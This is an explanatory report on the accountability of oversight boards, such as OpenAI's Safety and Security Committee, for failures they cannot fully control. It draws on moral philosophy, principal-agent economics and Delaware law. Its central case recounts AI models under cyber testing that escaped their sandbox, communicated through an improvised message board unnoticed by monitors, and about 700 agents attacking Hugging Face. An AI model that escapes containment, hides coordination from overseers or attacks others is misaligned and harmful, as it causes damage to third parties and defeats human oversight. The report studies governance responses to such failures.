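# Accountability of oversight boards for outcomes they cannot control

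## Oversight boards, their powers and the ways they are held accountable

An oversight board supervises an organisation's conduct without running it. Examples include police review commissions, university ethics committees and company audit committees. Regulators and outside auditors do related work, and this report calls all of them overseers. When the organisation fails, courts, legislators and the public usually want to know what the overseer was doing. Sometimes it could have done very little, but in other cases it had more power than it used and claims a lack of control as an excuse. Control here means the ability to change the probability of an outcome, which requires information, authority and time.

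In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running an internal test of how well its AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, all with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks, according to a company statement that appears in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

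OpenAI's oversight board for such matters is the Safety and Security Committee, whose members sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the state's terms for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring, lets the committee require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release. The committee can do this even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But halting a release would not have prevented the harm, which occurred during a test.

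It is unclear whether the committee could have stopped the test itself. The memorandum also provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, and the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* places more emphasis on release, since it requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capabilities, but requires them during development only for a model at the higher "Critical" level. The committee's powers can therefore be read narrowly, as letting it delay a product but not stop an internal test, or broadly, in which case it could have refused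 the test if it had known enough to do so.

According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, there were two months of warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 May, AI agents that should have been working in isolation began communicating through an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI patched before restarting its cyber evaluations three days later. Soon after, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. As of September, it was still not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier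 sandbox failures.

### Kinds of board and what they can do

Four kinds of body oversee AI developers, the companies that train and deploy advanced AI models. A board committee, such as OpenAI's, is a group of the organisation's own directors with a special remit. A trust, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, gives people with no financial stake in the company the right to choose some of its directors. An external board is a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. The best known is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. An outside assessor examines a developer's models or safeguards by agreement, and is called an embedded assessor if it works inside the developer with agreed access to systems and staff.

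What an oversight board can prevent depends on its powers. From weakest to strongest, these may include receiving reports, inspecting, advising, publishing findings, vetoing decisions and dismissing managers.

A board that only receives reports learns what managers know and choose to pass on. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes such an arrangement, in which company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases and the committee gets regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. Reporting can prevent failures that happen because nobody senior looked, since a manager who must brief a board has a reason to read the file first. It does nothing about a danger that the managers have misjudged. If OpenAI had sent the committee a fully candid report on 28 June, the report would presumably have described some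 odd activity that the responders had investigated and decided to leave alone.

Inspection lets overseers examine a company's systems for themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access can expose faults that management has missed. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. An inspector who asked in June which tests the monitors covered might well have discovered this. But inspectors see only what they think to examine, and finding a fault does not ensure that anyone will fix it.

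Advice helps when managers would act differently if someone explained the risk to them, but not when they already understand the risk and accept it. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing, according to a New York Times story carried by DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A purely advisory board could not have overruled them either. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) similarly says that an ethics board can usually urge directors to be cautious but cannot force them.

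An adviser is harder to ignore when it can publish its findings. Publication works best against slow failures that would embarrass the company and that outsiders can follow, but it is too slow for a harm that unfolds over a weekend. Meta may decline its board's policy recommendations, but a founding member argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that publishing an assessment of Meta's response to each one has created some public accountability. The right to publish also tends to come with conditions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of Apollo Research, one of the four assessors at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests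 to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell its readers so.

A board with a veto can stop anything that comes before it for a decision. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in court in May 2026 that it had formally requested the delay of a model twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. When and why the committee made these requests is not public. A veto over releases can prevent the harm that an unsafe product would do to its users, but not harm that happens before the release decision, including during testing. A veto can also have limited legal force. Schuett and colleagues note that even an external board with a binding contract cannot make a company comply. The worst legal consequence for a company that defies the board is liability for breach of contract.

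The power to dismiss managers is the strongest, because it affects everything they do, including the many choices that never come to a board for a decision. An executive who expects to lose the job over a careless test has a reason to run a careful one. But a board will seldom sack a chief executive over one sandbox, and doing so after the event would not repair the damage. In OpenAI's case, the nonprofit's board can remove the company's directors, who can normally replace its executives. As of September 2026, however, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so its members would mostly have been removing themselves.

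An oversight body can hold a strong power without the weaker ones it needs to know when to act. OpenAI's committee, for example, can veto releases but may have few independent ways of finding out what happens in the laboratory.

### Why the overseer usually knows less

Economists usually model this as a relationship between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, the person or organisation that carries it out. The principal depends on how the agent does the task. For example, a homeowner (the principal) who hires a builder (the agent) can see whether a wall is straight but not whether the wiring behind it is safe. The builder can check the wiring but may want to finish quickly. The agent knows things the principal does not, and also does things the principal cannot watch. These are separate problems, but neither would matter much if the principal and agent wanted exactly the same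 thing.

A board is the principal of the managers it supervises, but it is also an agent of shareholders, a charity's beneficiaries or the public. These groups know even less about the board's work than the board knows about the managers' work.

Oversight boards lack information partly because their members have limited time. Directors often work part-time and rely on information from management, as Schuett and colleagues observe, and OpenAI's committee consists entirely of part-time board members. Boards also depend on what others choose to tell them. The California Attorney General secured for the committee's chair the right to attend the company's board meetings and to receive all safety information that the company's board receives. This protects the chair from being cut out by fellow directors, but it doesn't help if executives never gave the information to the company's board. Sometimes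 the company itself lacks the information. For about a week, OpenAI's own security staff did not know that their models had attacked anyone, so they could not have told the committee even if they had been fully candid.

The problem is worse for boards outside the company, which is an argument for keeping them inside it. Schuett and colleagues expect internal boards to get information more easily than external ones, because they have better networks and a better sense of how the company works, but to find it harder to play an adversarial role.

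A board is partly responsible for what it doesn't know, though. Under the memorandum, OpenAI's company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. If it has none, its board had the authority to fix this.

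### Accountability to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which might be a court, a legislature, a body of shareholders or the public. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the later literature uses this definition, which is narrower than the everyday one, where "accountable" often means little more than "to blame".

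Under this definition, a company that voluntarily publishes a frank report is open, but it is accountable only if someone can question it and act on the answers. Newspaper readers can blame a board for being inattentive without hearing its explanation, so their blame alone does not make it accountable.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had plenty of forums to answer to. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement describes the experimental model as "released", whereas OpenAI says it was being tested internally. The difference matters a great deal to a committee whose clearest power is over releases. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called for Congress to investigate and attributed the failure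 to the company's own engineering and policy choices.

It is harder to find a forum to which the committee itself must answer. Kolter answered questions under oath, but in a private lawsuit, Musk v. Altman, and two months before the attack. The memorandum provides for the Attorney General's office to meet with the nonprofit twice a year, but the directors who must be available belong to a different committee, on mission and strategy. The nonprofit's board can judge the committee, but the committee's members also sit on that board. In Bovens's terms, the committee is one of the forums to which OpenAI's managers answer, but it has little obligation to explain itself to outsiders.

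### Four meanings of "responsible"

If a forum does examine the committee's conduct, it may ask whether the committee was responsible for the attack. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that such a question combines several different ones. In his example, a sea captain is responsible for the safety of his ship, gets drunk and is responsible for its loss. The first use of "responsible" refers to the captain's duty and the second to his causing the loss. Four meanings of the word matter for boards, and the answer for the committee is different under each.

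Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. It does not imply fault, and Hart allowed that a storm can be causally responsible. The AI agents and the engineers who restarted the evaluations on 7 July clearly contributed. The committee could have contributed only by failing to act, and only if acting would have changed the odds. Its causal share is close to nothing if its powers are read narrowly and nobody had told it anything, but could be substantial if its powers are read broadly and it had received the June warning.

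Role responsibility comes with a position, regardless of what happens afterward. The committee's share of it is large on either reading, because its written remit is to oversee and review safety practices in both the development and deployment of models, and internal testing is part of development. On the narrow reading, the committee therefore had a duty to oversee internal testing that it had no power to stop.

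Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists as defendants the nonprofit, the company and a hundred placeholders for parties the state has yet to identify, but does not name any member of the safety committee. The nonprofit could therefore be held liable for a failure that its safety committee had little part in causing. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face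 Hack*, 2026).

Blameworthiness, which Hart treated as the moral counterpart of legal liability, requires fault. The actor must have known about the problem, or been able to find out, and must have been able to do something about it. Whether the committee meets these conditions depends on facts that are not public, including the extent of its veto. It deserves little blame if it asked in June whether the monitors covered the cyber tests and got a false answer. If it never asked about testing in its nearly two years with the remit, it deserves much more, even if it had no power to stop a test.

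## When it is fair to judge a board by outcomes it does not control

A board under criticism may try to avoid questions about what it knew and could have done by offering a short argument:

1. People are blameworthy only for what they control.
2. The board did not control the developer's conduct.
3. So the board is not blameworthy for the result.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 sounds like common sense, though people often violate it when they judge one another. Premise 2 treats control as something a board either has or lacks, but most boards have some control.

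### Blame and luck

Philosophers call premise 1 the Control Principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of a woman who steps on your toes. The principle explains why you stop blaming her once you learn that someone pushed her. It also implies that two people who differ only in things beyond their control deserve the same judgement.

People often judge others partly by outcomes they did not control. Suppose two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail, but only one of them has a child in his path. Most people blame that driver more, although neither controlled where the child was. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s as "moral luck". The drivers' case involves resultant luck, which is luck in how things turn out.

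Boards have resultant luck too. Two safety committees might never ask how their companies test dangerous models. If one company's sandbox holds and the other's fails, only the committee at the company whose sandbox failed will have to explain itself to a legislature, although both did equally little to oversee testing.

Philosophers disagree about whether the unlucky party really is more to blame. Michael Moore thinks so, because he thinks this best explains why we resent people more when they cause harm and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves. Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility from its degree. On his view, the driver who hits the child is responsible for more things but is no more blameworthy. David Enoch compares the problem to judging a basketball coach's choice of player for the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice by the odds she faced, whether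 or not the ball goes in, and Enoch argues that this assessment predicts her future decisions better than the result does.

Enoch's point seems especially strong for boards, since a forum often has to decide whether to keep one. The view he shares with Zimmerman preserves premise 1 but does not excuse a careless board. A committee that never asked about testing is just as blameworthy if nothing goes wrong, and this applies to many committees that nobody has heard of.

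Premise 1 also excuses too much if a board applies it consistently. Luck affects people's circumstances and characters as well as the results of their actions. A director could plead that she happened to join a reckless company, or that she is deferential by temperament, but then the managers could plead that they did not create the competition that made them hurry. Nagel saw that if we discount everything people do not control, the area of legitimate judgement shrinks to "an extensionless point". A board therefore cannot use the strict principle to excuse itself while still blaming management. It needs a more modest version, which excuses people for results they could not affect but not for their own choices.

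Someone who is not at fault for a disaster may still owe something afterwards. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel and which may include a willingness to compensate the victim. Susan Wolf regards taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions as a virtue, similar to generosity because it goes beyond what justice requires. For a blameless board, this might mean opening its minutes to investigators and admitting what it missed. Lack of control would not excuse a refusal, because the board can choose to do both.

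### Offices that answer for whatever happens

Under the British convention of ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to Parliament for what the department does, including the mistakes of officials the minister has never met. Lord Carrington resigned as foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although the decision to invade was Argentina's.

This looks like a counterexample to premise 1, but a minister can be accountable in Bovens's sense without being personally to blame.

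The convention also gives ministers authority in return. *No! Minister* advises British civil servants who disagree to accept, in the end, the verdict of the "publicly accountable Minister". Ministers therefore have the final say in the departments they answer for. An advisory board that accepted the same burden would be answering for decisions that someone else made.

Taking responsibility can get in the way of accountability. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) recalls criticizing officials who regularly announce that they accept full responsibility. The announcement makes them look courageous and reassures the public that someone is in charge, but it also tends to end the debate before anyone has worked out who contributed to the failure. A board chair who resigns the morning after a disaster could have the same effect. It is fair to make a board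 explain any disaster that happened under its oversight, but whether to condemn the board depends on what it did.

### Partial control, and the power to speak or leave

A board that says it did not control an outcome may mean that it could not guarantee a good one, or that it could not change the odds. No board can guarantee a good outcome, so the first meaning does not excuse a bad one.

Thompson notes that officials who plead that they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their range of options. His example is the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. American regulators may have had to allow riskier deep-water drilling, but they had the authority to insist that oil companies spend more on safety to match the risk. Similarly, OpenAI's committee may have been unable to cancel a cyber test on the narrow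 reading of its powers. It could still have asked who was monitoring the test and delayed the next release until it got an answer.

Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Overseers can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if mistakes of that kind were likely, as when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. By this standard, a safety committee needed to know that a company racing to release models might cut corners in testing them, but it did not need to predict that AI agents would improvise a message board.

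A board with no formal powers can still object, in private or in public, and its members can resign. More than a hundred officials in the first Trump administration resigned on principle, many of them together (Clark 2022). Their power was clearest when several senior officials threatened to leave together to deter an abuse. Members of oversight boards can also resign together. According to the Revolving Door Project, nearly all the members of the board that oversees the Fulbright scholarships resigned in June 2025 and published a statement, in protest at what they called the administration's meddling in the choice of award recipients.

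Resigning has drawbacks, though, and not everyone who stays is complicit. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (2021), a former official describes agonising for months over whether silence made her complicit and whether leaving would let down her colleagues. A speaker in a Canadian parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca argued that if senior public servants had to resign every time someone misrepresented their advice, the country would soon run out of competent ones brave enough to disagree with a minister. Safety boards face the same problem, because the most careful member may be the first to leave and the hardest to replace.

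A board need not resign at the first disagreement, and confidentiality duties may limit what it can publish. But a board that knew of a serious danger and neither objected nor resigned can't say there was nothing it could do.

### The reassurance a board lends

A board can also make a disaster more likely if investors, regulators and employees check the company less because they believe the board is checking. Even if the board has no control over the company, it can stop lending the company its name. If it stays silent when it knows that people are relying on checks it does not make, it contributes to the danger.

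Credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007 are a useful comparison. They could not forbid banks to sell bad mortgage securities, but the banks needed high ratings to persuade investors that the securities were safe. A member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission called the agencies "reputational intermediaries" for this reason. Thompson writes that some of the agencies' analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities, and rejects the excuse that pressure from the banks left them no choice. The agencies could have lowered the ratings earlier than they did.

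The analogy is imperfect because the agencies vouched for particular products and earned a great deal of money from it, while an oversight board may vouch for a company merely by existing. The argument is stronger when a board has approved a specific release, and stronger still when someone has made an important decision because of the board. If the members of OpenAI's committee knew that they could not oversee internal testing, and let California believe they could when the state agreed not to oppose the restructuring, they would share responsibility for that false belief.

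A board can limit how much it reassures people by publishing what it does not check. Even a board that makes others less careful may prevent more harm than it causes. The objection is strongest against a board that catches very little and has a high reputation.

### Many hands

When many people each had a little control, another excuse is that the failure was everyone's and therefore nobody's in particular. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. For example, in another transcript on openparliament.ca, a member at a Canadian parliamentary hearing asked a witness to confirm her earlier answer about the failure to warn Michael Chong, a fellow MP, that he was being targeted. The member recalled her saying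 that "no one person is responsible for the failure".

To judge responsibility for a failure, Thompson asks whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause it, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects blaming whoever is at the top, because this punishes people who may have been unable to prevent the failure. He also rejects blaming only the organisation, because this treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

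A common excuse in organisations is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for everybody. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Suppose a safety committee never opened a monitoring log that an engineer had falsified. Either failure alone would have kept the committee ignorant. Each would have been necessary without the other, so neither party can escape responsibility by pointing to the other.

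It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly. Even if nobody is responsible for an entire oil spill, somebody was responsible for skipping a particular precaution. Braham and van Hees (2009) similarly argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that theorists conclude too quickly that responsibility disappears in joint action. In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it.

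The Hugging Face attack looks more like fragmentation, since different people misread the early signs, advised against stopping the evaluation and restarted the tests. If the committee failed to ask about testing, it is responsible for that omission and whatever it made more likely, but not for the whole attack.

Even added together, these faults may seem small beside the harm, because a series of modest mistakes can produce an enormous harm. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, accepts this and proposes that after a failure, an organisation should appoint particular people to watch for structural defects and correct them or recommend corrections. If they neglect the task, "we will know whom to blame" for the next disaster, even if many other people contributed to it.

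This is a good reason to have oversight boards and hold them to account, but only under certain conditions. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, so that they cannot fairly claim that they were compelled or did not know. If an organisation gives its overseer neither independence nor information, the overseer is mostly there to take the blame. Independence and knowledge conflict, much as they do in the choice between an internal and an external board.

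### What an outcome reveals about conduct

The case for judging a board by its conduct seems strong so far, but outsiders seldom see that conduct. They see the outcome and have to decide how much to infer from it.

Management accountants long had a simple rule called the controllability principle. *Noncontrollable Costs and Responsibility Accounting* (1985), following an earlier paper by Baiman, defines it as evaluating people only on factors they control. Accountants usually take the factors people control to mean the outcomes they affect. For example, a factory manager should not lose a bonus because head office raised the rent. The usual worry is that breaking the rule demotivates managers and causes stress.

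Some accounting researchers now doubt that it is always best to judge people only by what they can control. Goizueta Business School's *Managers’ performance measures and their work behavior* describes a survey of 432 business managers and the researchers' argument that less controllable measures can also do good. In an experiment in Zureich (2023), *The (Un)Controllability Principle*, people made better decisions when their pay depended partly on factors they could not control, such as their peers' performance. Zureich attributes this to people learning more from information when their pay depends on it. A firm might accept some unfairness for that benefit, but the benefit is a weaker reason to blame someone.

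In *Moral hazard and observability*, the economist Bengt Holmström (1979) asked when a principal who cannot see what an agent does should use a piece of information in the agent's contract. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that an extra signal is worth using if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, beyond what the outcome already reveals. Steven Shavell independently published the same central result that year, according to the Nobel Prize (2016) committee's explanation of the work.

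Let *a* be the agent's action, *x* the outcome and *y* the extra signal. Write *f(x, y; a)* for the probability (or probability density) of seeing that outcome and that signal together when the agent takes that action. The signal is useless exactly when this can be split into two factors:

*f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)*

The action appears only in *h*, which does not contain *y*, so once you know the outcome, the signal cannot help you work out what the agent did. If no such split exists, the signal carries some information about the action, and a better contract would use it.

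In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks, but the machine can also fail because of a component he doesn't control. If an inspection can show which part failed, he should be paid more when it was that component than when it was one he controls. Although he can't control whether that component fails, knowing that it did makes his effort easier to judge.

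In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) reinterprets the controllability principle to mean that a firm should pay people on the most informative measure available, which may include things they do not control, such as the performance of rivals. If OpenAI's spokesperson is right that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, the sandbox failure reveals less about OpenAI's committee in particular. But this comparison can mislead, because if every laboratory has a lax board, each board will look normal beside the others.

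An insurance example in the lecture bears on how harshly to judge boards after very large disasters. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much is stolen, the householder should pay a fixed amount of the loss and the insurer should cover the rest, however large. This is because the amount stolen gives no further evidence of the precautions taken. Likewise, the scale of the damage from a failed test is not additional evidence against a board that could affect only whether the test went wrong, but it does matter if the board could also have demanded better containment.

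But the principle is about designing incentives, so it doesn't show that a penalty is deserved. In Holmström's model, the principal has chosen a contract that makes the agent work hard, and so knows that the agent did. The agent still loses money after a bad result, because otherwise the incentive would disappear. That may be acceptable as a term of employment both sides agreed to beforehand, but it would be perverse to condemn the agent as negligent on the same basis. Blaming a board requires real uncertainty about what it did, and evidence that reduces that uncertainty.

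### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose we initially think a board is equally likely to be diligent or negligent. We then learn either that the developer has had a serious failure or that the board never sent management a written warning. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives the results in the last column.

| What we learn | Probability if diligent | Probability if negligent | Revised probability of negligence |
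|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, board has strong powers | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Failure, board has weak powers | 18% | 20% | 53% |
| Failure, board has no powers | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| No written warning | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The 67% comes from a hypothetical group of 200 boards with strong powers, half of them diligent and half negligent. Ten of the diligent boards and 20 of the negligent ones see a failure, so two-thirds of the boards with failures are negligent. With weak powers, the figures are 18 and 20, so a failure is barely evidence of negligence. With no powers, a failure is no evidence of negligence, and it is a mistake to think worse of the board because of it.

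In every row, the missing warning is stronger evidence against the board than the failure is, even when the board has no power except to warn. This is the main reason "we had no control" is often a poor defence, since a board that could not affect the outcome could usually still have left a record of trying.

We can also combine the two kinds of evidence if we assume they are independent once we know whether the board was diligent. If a failure occurs under a board with strong powers that never sent a warning, the probability that the board was negligent rises to 89%. If the board did send a warning, the probability falls to 33%, lower than before the failure.

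These results depend a good deal on the share of boards we assume are negligent to begin with. If one board in ten is negligent, a failure under strong powers raises the probability of negligence from 10% to only 18%. Even at the table's 67%, a forum that condemned every board after a failure would be wrong a third of the time.

### What follows for incentives

Suppose that diligence takes board members $10,000 worth of time, and that they care only about average gains and losses. If the board has strong powers, diligence cuts the chance of a failure by ten percentage points. A penalty of $100,000 after each failure is then just enough to make diligence worthwhile.

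If the board's powers are weak, diligence cuts the chance of a bad outcome by only two percentage points, so the penalty has to be $500,000. A diligent board would still have an 18% chance of paying it, for an average loss of $90,000. Sensible people would turn down the seat or demand a large fee. If the board has no powers, even a very large penalty gives it no reason to work harder.

Penalising a missing warning is much cheaper. Diligence cuts the chance that no warning is on file by 60 percentage points, so a penalty of about $17,000 is enough, and a diligent board would lose about $3,300 on average. Holmström's general point is that the principal ends up paying for the extra risk an agent bears. A company or state that wants more diligence from a weak board should therefore give it more powers or examine its conduct more closely, rather than raise the penalty for failure, which is more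 expensive.

Examining conduct costs money too, but a forum doesn't have to do it all the time. Holmström shows that information can be useful even if the principal collects it only after a bad enough outcome, or at random. A forum could therefore open a board's records after every serious incident and after a few randomly chosen years without one. Without the random reviews, a careless board that was lucky enough to avoid incidents would never have to answer for its conduct.

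### Where the model fails

Rare disasters are the hardest case. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% under a diligent board and 0.2% under a negligent one. A catastrophe would raise the probability of negligence from 50% to 67%, but ten years without one would lower it only to 49.7%. The penalty for a catastrophe would have to be $10 million to justify $10,000 worth of diligence, and few directors could pay it. Near misses are more useful because there are more of them. The earlier failures at OpenAI in May, June and July were a chance to judge its overseers before anyone outside the company came to harm.

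There are also too few AI safety boards, and too few disasters, to estimate how often failures happen under diligent or negligent boards. If two people agree that a negligent board would have had a failure 20% of the time, but one thinks a diligent board would have had one 18% of the time and the other thinks 5%, the first will put the probability of negligence at 53% and the second at 80%. The two readings of the OpenAI committee's veto could easily produce a gap of this kind, turning a dispute over the board's powers into one over whether it was negligent. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision more harshly once it has turned out badly, will probably push people's estimates against the board.

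Holmström's result establishes that an informative signal has some value if it costs nothing to collect, but the value may be tiny. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* demonstrates that the principle can also fail when a mathematical shortcut in the original proof is invalid, although Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb describe it as widely considered the most robust result in its field. A broader definition of an informative signal restores the principle in all but knife-edge cases. For boards, this possible failure is a smaller problem than the missing probabilities.

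In practice, boards will respond to whatever outsiders measure. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts. If boards learn that a missing warning counts against them, more negligent ones will send warnings. Suppose the share of negligent boards that send warnings rises from 20% to 70%, while the share of diligent boards stays at 80%. A missing warning then raises the probability of negligence only to 60%. Some diligent boards may also prefer to warn in conversation because they fear a written record will turn up in a lawsuit.

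A forum can reduce the problem by reading the warnings as well as counting them. Any board can advise management every quarter to take testing risks seriously. It is much harder to fake a record showing that, before the failure, the board warned in a memo that the monitors did not cover the cyber tests and then held back a release in response.

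## What the law holds overseers liable for

Courts mostly judge overseers by what they did, but the standard varies widely. Company directors rarely have to pay unless they acted in bad faith. Statutes protect many public supervisors even when they were careless. Auditors have the least protection, since their clients can sue them for ordinary negligence.

### Directors and the duty of oversight

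OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are Delaware corporations. Their directors owe the company a duty of care, which concerns how attentively they act, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit.

In 1996, the Delaware judge William Allen laid the foundation of the modern rule on oversight in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a healthcare company, paid doctors for consulting and research, although federal law forbade paying them to refer certain patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid the government and others about $250 million. Shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

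Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1963 that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Chancellor William Allen read this narrowly in the 1996 Caremark decision. He wrote that directors may assume employees are honest, but must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system, because they can't supervise it without information. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show that they had not tried in good faith.

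Caremark's directors had probably done enough. The company had an internal audit plan and an ethics manual, and lawyers had advised the board that the contracts were lawful. Allen did not expect directors to know everything that about 7,000 employees were doing in ninety branches. He also refused to infer a breach from the size of the loss, which is broadly consistent with Holmström's insurance example.

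Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions linked to a Ponzi scheme, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. A federal agency found that its anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight", yet the court dismissed the shareholders' suit. The board had received yearly presentations from a compliance officer, and its audit committee had reviewed the programme every quarter. Holland wrote that the shareholders were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

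After *Stone*, directors can be liable if they completely failed to set up a reporting system, or if they had one but consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases, they must have known that they were not doing their duty.

### Why bad faith is the threshold

A Delaware statute lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Where a charter does this, as AmSouth's did, shareholders who prove only carelessness cannot recover damages from the directors. *Stone* treats conscious neglect as disloyalty, so the charter cannot excuse it.

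There is also a policy argument for a demanding test for liability. Allen thought it would make qualified people more willing to serve on boards. A careful director may turn down a seat if the penalty for failure is too high. He added that investors who spread their money across many companies can accept more risk, and that directors who feared paying for losses would avoid risky projects. The test works well for shareholders, but people outside the company cannot diversify away the risk that its product will injure them.

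The legal test is more lenient than Thompson's moral test, because a Delaware director who negligently failed to learn of a danger will usually pay nothing. A board may therefore be to blame even if a lawsuit against it is dismissed.

### When ignorance counts against a board

For some years the rule seemed almost impossible for shareholders to satisfy. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019) then allowed a claim against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream manufacturer whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the results, but the board's minutes contained no discussion of listeria until February 2015, after a recall had begun.

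The lower court had dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and government inspections, so the court thought the shareholders were really complaining that these controls had worked badly. Strine answered that the controls operated below the board. No board committee dealt with food safety, and managers were not required to report on it to the directors. Because Blue Bell made essentially one product, its safety was "mission critical", and the board had to "try" to monitor it. Strine said the complaint was that the board had no system for doing so, and that he was therefore not judging after the fact how effective a system had been.

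Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied the same reasoning after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had five standing committees, but none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee, which handled risk in general, never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both a missing reporting system and a failure to respond to a red flag. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

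In neither *Marchand* nor the 2021 Boeing ruling did a judge find that directors had actually breached their duty. Both decisions came before trial, when the court had to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations were true. To win, shareholders must show that:

1. the board had no reporting system for a central risk, or consciously disregarded what the system told it;
2. the directors knew they were failing in their duty;
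3. the failure caused the company's loss, although Allen noted that directors may instead have the burden of disproving this.

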